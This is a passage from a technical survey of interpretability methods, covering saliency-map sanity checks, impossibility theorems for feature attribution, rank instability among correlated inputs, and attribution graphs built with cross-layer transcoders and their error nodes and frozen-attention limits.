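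$$\varepsilon \sum_j \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

so training on the worst case shrinks the gradient at every pixel that doesn't help the classifier enough. The cleaner map describes only the new network, which has learned to rely on different things.

### Saliency maps that barely depend on the network

Clean saliency maps can mislead because people judge them by eye. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts two sanity checks that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. The second trains the network on random labels, so it can't learn to recognise anything. A map that explains what the network learned should change in both cases. Only two of the tested methods fully passed. Most of the others still produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten digit for a network that could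 do no better than guess.

Integrated gradients with a black baseline multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the difference between the pixel and black, so a black background scores exactly zero whatever the weights are. The map of a white digit on a black background will therefore trace the digit even if the network's weights are random.

Later work made the check more precise and showed its limits. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) adapted it to time series, randomising the network one layer at a time from the output back to the input and measuring how similar the map stays to the original. It also cites a 2021 result by Yona and Greenfeld, who found that the outcome of such checks depends on the data, so they can't be the only way to compare methods. As with the random-network checks for dictionaries, failing is informative but passing proves little. A method that turned the weights into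 meaningless speckle would pass, because new weights would give new speckle.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a 2019 study that altered images so that the attribution map changed arbitrarily while the network's output stayed the same. The paper treats this as a sign of non-identifiability. Such changes are harder to deal with than a failed sanity check, which a researcher can address by choosing another method.

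### One score for opposite behaviours

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on IG, SHAP and every other attribution method that is complete and linear. No way of reading the scores alone is guaranteed to beat random guessing at whether the output rises or falls when one input increases slightly.

We can see why by comparing two models that each take a single input. The input is currently 5, the baseline is 0, and the user cares about input values between 4 and 6.

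1. Choose opposite behaviours near 5. Between 4 and 6, model A outputs $x$, which rises, and model B outputs $10 - x$, which falls. Both output 5 at the current value.
2. With only one input, completeness fixes the score at $f(5) - f(0)$. The behaviour near 5 doesn't enter into it, apart from the value at 5 itself.
3. Extend each model in a straight line from 4 down to 0 so that both output 2 at the baseline.
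4. Both models now have a score of 5 − 2 = 3.

| Input | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 (current) | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |

The argument doesn't depend on the value 3. If both models output 5 at the baseline, both scores are zero, even though both models' outputs still change with the input. Because of linearity, adding functions of other inputs doesn't change this input's score.

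Any rule for reading the scores must treat the two models alike. If it answers "falls" with probability $p$ when it sees a 3, it is right about model B with probability $p$ and about model A with probability $1 - p$. The theorem states this for any pair of behaviours as

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the corresponding minimum for the second behaviour. A coin flip achieves equality.

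This failure is structural for complete and linear methods. Even with enough samples to compute SHAP exactly, both models would score 3. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that limiting how steep the models may be doesn't help either. Plain gradients do distinguish A from B, with scores of +1 and −1. They always work for small enough changes, but fail when the change is large enough for the slope to vary along the way.

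Researchers made this mistake when they used SHAP to study eligibility criteria for cancer trials. They concluded that criteria with scores near zero had no effect on patients' survival. That may be true, but scores near zero don't justify the conclusion.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define exactly what they want to know and then run the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, a user can test whether a classifier reacts to a watermark by altering the watermark and checking whether the output changes.

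They also calculate how many queries this takes. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of input. Then it can't hide a large reaction in a very narrow range, so every randomly chosen input has a fair chance of revealing it. For changes of up to $\delta$ in one input and a reaction of size $\varepsilon$, the chance of detecting a sensitive model with $n$ queries is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

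and the test never raises a false alarm. With $L = 1$, changes of up to 5% and a reaction of 1%, five queries detect a sensitive model 92% of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together. For ten pixels, getting above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. Direct queries are therefore cheap for a narrow question and hopeless as a way to explore every combination of inputs.

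### Ranking interchangeable inputs

Many users care less about the scores than about the ranking, such as which factor mattered most in a credit decision. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with each other, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful.** If one input has a higher score than another in a given model, it ranks higher.
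- **Stable.** The ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete.** The ranking decides every pair, without ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of IG and SHAP.)

Suppose two thermometers hang side by side and always agree. One training run produces the model $0.8A + 0.2B$, and another, from a different random seed, produces $0.2A + 0.8B$. Their predictions are identical, but A has four times B's score in the first model and a quarter of it in the second. The proof then takes three steps:

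1. A complete ranking must put one thermometer first. Suppose it is A.
2. A stable ranking must also put A first for the second model.
3. In the second model B has the higher score, so a faithful ranking must put B first, which is a contradiction.

Starting with B leads to the same contradiction in the first model. The argument applies to any attribution method and needs only two models that order the inputs differently. We should expect such models when the data and the training procedure treat both inputs alike, because the procedure is then equally likely to favour either one. More readings don't help if the thermometers keep agreeing.

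How unevenly the scores are split between two interchangeable inputs depends on how the model was trained. Lasso regression typically keeps one input and gives the other a score of zero. Random forests split the credit almost evenly as they add trees, but chance still determines which input scores slightly higher.

Caraker and colleagues propose solving this by training at least 25 models and averaging the size of each input's SHAP scores across them. In the example, both thermometers end up with nearly the same average. Some small random difference always remains, so the researcher also needs a rule for declaring a tie. They use a statistical test that treats inputs as tied if the gap between their averages is less than about two standard errors.

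This gives up completeness and, in one sense, faithfulness. The tie correctly describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but not the model a company has deployed. If thermometer A reads ten degrees too high, the first model's prediction is off by eight degrees and the second's by two. An engineer responsible for the first model needs to know that it relies mostly on A.

Twenty-five models may also be too few. In a standard breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell nucleus size have a correlation of 0.98, and retraining reversed their order in 48% of comparisons. Averaging over ten models reduced the rate only to 45%, and averaging over 25 reduced it to 30%. The rate fell to zero at 50, but there were only 50 models to draw from, so every set of 50 may have been the same set. According to Caraker and colleagues' formula, reducing the rate to 5% for this pair would take about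 120 models.

### What the theorems predict for language models

Language models probably satisfy both main assumptions of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem in some form. The first is that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about, which is true of an all-zero or padding input. The second is that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere, and large networks are very flexible. The proof covers continuous inputs, whereas text consists of separate tokens, but Bilodeau and colleagues expect the argument to carry over to inputs with more than a few possible values.

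Plain gradients are harder to justify when the input is made of tokens. Attribution methods for language models usually differentiate with respect to the embedding, the list of numbers that stands for each token. A tiny shift in an embedding doesn't correspond to any real text, so a gradient that is accurate for tiny shifts may be a poor guide to the effect of replacing or deleting a word.

The theorem covers every model that a flexible architecture can represent, but training may rarely produce models like A and B, so the worst case may not be typical. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem isn't confined to rare cases.

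The first is a calculation for the simple models $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the baseline inputs average zero and their squares average 0.75. The gradient is then positive when $a$ exceeds 0.5, while the attribution is positive only when $a$ exceeds 4. For the 31% of models in between, the attribution is negative even though a small increase in $x$ would raise the output.

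The second is an experiment on small networks trained on five tables and three image collections. The researchers tested whether attributions could show if increasing an input would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs at perturbed inputs, sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. However, the image test changed one pixel at a time, whereas people normally use maps to find whole regions. The experiment supports distrusting the scores by default, but none of the networks was a language model, so it doesn't show how often the scores mislead about a chatbot.

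Shapley values also account for redundancy, which deleting one sentence at a time misses. Suppose a prompt states the same fact in two sentences, and either is enough for the right answer. Deleting one changes nothing, so a user who tests each sentence this way would conclude that neither matters. SHAP, using deletion as the baseline, gives each sentence half the credit. A user could also find the redundancy by querying the model directly with both sentences deleted, but would have to think of that combination, and a prompt with 20 sentences has over a million combinations.

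Caraker and colleagues' theorem depends less on unusual models. When two inputs are interchangeable and training favours neither, half of all models will rank them in each order, so the failure is typical. It becomes rare as the difference in importance grows. If the average gap between two scores is $\Delta$ and it varies between training runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that a given run reverses the order is about $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$. That is 50% when there is no gap, 16% when the gap is one standard deviation, and 2% when it is two. Across 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, the formula was accurate for gaps of at least half a standard deviation. For smaller gaps it predicted reversals 40% of the time, compared with 18% in the data. Correlation alone does not make reversals common. In the breast cancer data, another pair with a correlation of 0.82 changed order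 only 2% of the time because one measurement was clearly more important.

These results come from models trained on tables, where each column keeps its meaning across examples. In a language model, the tenth token of a prompt has no fixed meaning, so a ranking makes sense only for a particular text. The proof still applies to two versions of a model reading the same prompt if they rely on different copies of a repeated fact. But few people can afford to train 25 large language models and average over them, and someone investigating a deployed model has little reason to. They can give up stability and keep a ranking faithful to that one model, as long as nobody assumes the ranking will hold after the next update.

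## Circuit graphs that leave part of the computation unexplained

Input attribution links an output to the input without describing the steps in between. To find those steps, researchers look for circuits, sets of internal components whose interactions produce a behaviour. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) drew circuits as attribution graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most nodes in these graphs are transcoder latents, and each edge shows how much one node contributes to another.

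Some of the contributions in such a graph come from nodes that nobody can interpret, and the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to the tokens it did. It can still look complete, because the contributions always add up to the model's real output on the prompt.

### How to build an attribution graph

Feedforward layers are nonlinear, so one latent's effect on a later one through such a layer depends on the rest of the input. A transcoder replaces the layer with latents that each write a fixed direction, which is why *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) proposed transcoders for circuit analysis. The replacement need not reduce accuracy. In the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], *DifFRACT* (2026) found that transcoders matched or slightly beat SAEs at equal sparsity in all six comparisons.

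Building a graph takes five steps:

1. Train transcoders for every feedforward layer. Ameisen and colleagues prefer cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose latents read from one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one.
2. Run the model on a single prompt. Record its attention patterns, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier token, and the divisors in its normalization layers. Treat both as constants from here on.
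3. At every layer and token, subtract the transcoders' output from the real layer's output. Add the difference back as a constant, called an error node.
4. Compute the edges. Each edge's weight is the direct-path attribution score given earlier for transcoders, extended to include paths through the frozen attention heads.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that hardly affect the output.

The edges into a latent add up exactly to its value before the activation function is applied. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backwards stops when it reaches one.

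To decide what to prune, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $\hat A$ is the resulting matrix, then

$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the influence of each node on each other node along paths of every length. By default they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. People then label the remaining latents and group related ones by hand.

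### Why an exact match can explain little

Suppose a layer outputs 10 and the transcoder outputs 7. The error node is then 3, which brings the total to 10. If the transcoder has learned nothing and outputs 0, the error node is 10 and the total is still 10. The total always matches the layer's output exactly because the error node is defined as the difference between the layer's output and the transcoder's.

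A harder test leaves out the error nodes and lets attention change as it normally would. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feedforward layers of the 18-layer model with their largest CLT (10 million latents), the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts.

The researchers score each graph in two ways. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by how much each node influences the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes.

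A hypothetical chain runs from an input token through two latents to the output. Each latent, and the output, gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error node. Completeness is 0.80, but replacement is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51. With only one latent, replacement rises to 0.64 while completeness stays at 0.80. A tool can therefore raise its replacement score just by producing shorter paths.

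This may explain much of the advantage of CLTs. On one example prompt, the CLT graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40, which are close to the two replacement scores. This check is rough because the scores and path lengths come from different prompts.

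Published scores are not always comparable. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) says that the versions of these scores used on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, count only latents that the user has put into groups. An ungrouped latent therefore lowers the score, just as an error node would.

Neither score measures whether anyone can understand the graph. The Anthropic researchers reported in their companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

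### Error nodes in larger and better transcoders

Better training shrinks the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues saw large but diminishing gains in both scores as they added latents, and the biggest improvement came from switching to CLTs. Their largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The error was 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even with 30 million latents.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, compared four CLT designs on Qwen3-8B, each with 32,768 latents per layer. Some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. When every layer had ten active latents per token, the FVU was over 40% in layers 15–19 and under 4% in the last layer. Their own design ranks the latents of all layers together and keeps the top 360, which moved active latents from the last layers to the middle ones. The graph scores are averages over 100 prompts:

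| CLT design | Active latents per token | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, ten latents in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Completeness rose by only 0.008 between the two TopK designs, while replacement rose by 0.04. The chain example suggests that replacement rose more because a small improvement at every step compounds along a path. JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score, probably because its extra active latents gave the graph more paths.

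Reconstruction error is therefore an imperfect guide to the quality of a graph. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports that training directly on the replacement score gave unstable and noisy results. Its ordinary CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B reach a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95. Those models are much smaller than Qwen3-8B, so the higher scores don't show that the recipe is better.

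Widening the dictionary alone reduces error slowly. In the design that ranks latents across layers, error fell by about 11% with each doubling of the dictionary. At that rate, halving the error would take about 76 times as many latents. The fit covers only a fourfold range of widths and has no constant term, so it can't show whether CLTs have an error floor like the one in SAE scaling laws.

Error nodes can also dominate a graph when the input is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled words and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Training the CLT on such text might help, though nobody can anticipate every kind of unusual prompt.

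Larger CLTs also have drawbacks. Twelve prompts led Claude 3.5 Haiku to say "during", but no single latent was active on all of them, and latents became more specific as the CLT grew. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same small changes in the 18-layer model and in its local copy, which has frozen attention and error nodes. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but diverged over further layers. The sizes of the effects diverged more with larger dictionaries, and the directions possibly did too. A wider CLT can therefore fit the activations better but predict the effects of interventions less well.

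### What frozen attention leaves out

Even a perfect transcoder, which would remove every error node, would not explain why the model attended where it did. For example, a model completes the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt".

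Graphs for multiple-choice questions have the same problem. A model asked when the Second World War ended answers "B", and the graph traces this answer to the letter B next to the correct date. The graph doesn't show how the model recognised the date as correct. Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention frozen when they test their graphs by intervention, so those tests can't detect the omission.

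This gap comes from a design choice, and the model's weights contain what is needed to fill it. Leaving aside position information and scaling, an attention head scores how much token $i$ should attend to token $j$ as

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the activations at the two tokens and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's weights. If each activation is a sum of latent contributions, $x_i = \sum_a f_a$ and $x_j = \sum_b g_b$, then

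$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, g_b$$

so every pair of latents gets its own share of the score. In the first example, a large share would probably belong to the pair "this token is Aunt" and "the previous token was Aunt". The drawback is the number of pairs. With 100 active latents at each token, one head has 10,000 of them for every two tokens.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explained attention patterns by interactions of this kind and added them to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* shows how to make these interactions more compact by splitting a head's scoring into a few low-dimensional components. In language models, some of these components matched categories of meaning and others binding, which links items that belong together. But the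 standard tools don't yet include these methods. *CLT-Forge* still freezes attention, and Draye and colleagues list attention attribution as an important next step.

Graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for familiar names suppress "can't answer" latents. To explain why the model invents a fact, a researcher may need to know what kept the "can't answer" latents off. Ameisen and colleagues found these latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. This method works when the researcher already suspects which prompts to compare.

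### Estimating interventions with gradients

Researchers can also look for circuits among a model's own parts, such as attention heads, without training a transcoder. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts that differ in one relevant detail, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how the output changes. They must repeat this for each component, which takes a lot of compute when a model has thousands of them.

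Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. If $a$ is a component's activation in the first run, $a'$ its activation in the second, and $m$ the measured output, the estimated effect is

$$(a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

This assumes the output keeps changing at the rate measured in the first run. The assumption fails badly when a component is saturated, meaning it has already pushed a later part of the network to its limit.

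For example, let the output be $m = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$, and suppose patching one component changes $a$ from 8 to 0. The output falls from 0.9997 to 0.5. But the curve is almost flat at 8, with a slope of 0.0003, so attribution patching predicts a fall of only 0.003. A researcher who ranked components by that estimate would discard this one.

Later variants fix the saturation problem by averaging the slope at several points between the two activations, as integrated gradients does. In the example, the slopes at 0.8, 2.4, 4.0, 5.6 and 7.2 average 0.0624, and multiplying by the change of 8 gives a fall of 0.50. This takes five gradient computations instead of one, but still far less compute than thousands of patched runs. Researchers can fix the same problem in attention heads that already put nearly all their weight on one token by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients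 only for the later effects.

Even exact patching can miss components, because the result depends on how they work together. Researchers can disable a component in a normal run (noising) or restore it in a disrupted run (denoising):

| How two components combine | Disable one | Restore one |
|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary (AND) | Output fails | No change |
| Either is enough (OR) | No change | Output recovers |
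| Their effects add up (ADDER) | Output partly fails | Output partly recovers |

Disabling components one at a time misses the OR pair, and restoring them one at a time misses the AND pair. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) therefore combines the two interventions, which recovers all three arrangements and distinguishes between them.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

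An OR pair also shows why a circuit may not be unique. A circuit with only the first component reproduces the behaviour, as does one with only the second or one with both. Méloux and colleagues reported in 2025 that small networks can have many circuits that fit the same behaviour, and that a single circuit can have many interpretations.

As with other non-identifiable explanations, more prompts of the same kind wouldn't settle which circuit is right. Disabling the first component would rule out the circuit that contains only that component, because the real network would keep working. Some explanations will still lead to the same prediction for every planned intervention. A researcher who only wants to predict the results of those interventions can use any of these explanations, but a claim about how the network computes its answer needs stronger evidence.

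CLTs can give the wrong explanation even when they reconstruct every layer perfectly. Suppose one layer turns "Dallas" or "Houston" into "Texas", and the next turns "Texas" into "Austin". A faithful CLT would use one latent for each step. But a single "Dallas" latent could write "Texas" to the first layer's output and "Austin" to the second's, and a "Houston" latent could do the same. This shortcut would reconstruct both outputs equally well with one active latent instead of two, so a sparsity penalty favours it.

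The resulting graph runs straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". It implies that replacing "Texas" with "California" between the two layers would change nothing, but the network would actually answer "Sacramento". *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrated this problem in a Boolean toy model with a known circuit, where the CLT turned circuits with several steps into sums of one-step circuits.

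Something similar may happen in real models. When the 18-layer model completed an analogy about Copenhagen, the per-layer graph had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the CLT replaced with latents in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues like the simpler graph, but they also saw Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other in the per-layer version, an interaction that CLT graphs can't show.

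The shortcut is a structural failure of the usual CLT objective, because it remains when the error is zero. It also shortens paths, which makes the replacement score harder to interpret. In per-layer transcoders, the shortcut would not reduce the number of active latents, because each layer needs its own. Their graphs have longer paths and lower replacement scores, but that could be because they describe the computation more faithfully.

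### Tests against known mechanisms

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by switching off latents in the real model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is fairly good evidence, though some of the agreement is expected from the setup. With attention frozen, an intervention on one latent will almost certainly affect the latents directly connected to it as the graph predicts, so the informative effects are those further downstream.

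Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested such later effects in Qwen3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model they traced wrote "an", and the graph suggested that latents for "accountant" had activated others that promote "an". When the correct article was "an", switching off the planning latents made it less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. These effects were much weaker when the researchers held all other latents fixed, so the planning latents were acting partly through intermediate ones, as the graph had suggested.

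Other groups have checked graphs against circuits that researchers had already found by different methods. Neuronpedia describes how Goodfire used CLT graphs to study GPT-2's "greater than" circuit.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which earlier work had traced to 28 neurons in one layer. In three public transcoders, most of the latents that wrote to the same part of the activation space closely matched one of those neurons. Removing these latents' contributions cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. They ran a similar check on latents that track the model's position in a line of text. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest followed the activity of a single neuron.

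Transcoders can recover known mechanisms, but perhaps mainly where the mechanism already consists of readable neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how a layer of Gemma 3 4B and its transcoder respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron-like latents alone did equally well, while the remaining latents scored about 0.05. This is weak support for graph edges that run through the remaining latents, though a test of small changes may miss some of what those latents do.

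Wider transcoders added few reproducible latents. As width grew from about 32,000 to 1 million, the number of latents with a close match in a second training run rose only from 9,800 to 22,000. The latter is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately, but only about half of the matched latents in the widest transcoder were neuron-like.

Undertraining probably accounts for part of this. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents, many of the latents that didn't resemble neurons had barely moved from their random starting directions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the latents at neuron directions instead, training converged faster and left fewer dead latents. The share of latents whose reading direction resembled a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%, but much of that resemblance was there from the start, so the increase is weak evidence of what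 training alone would find.
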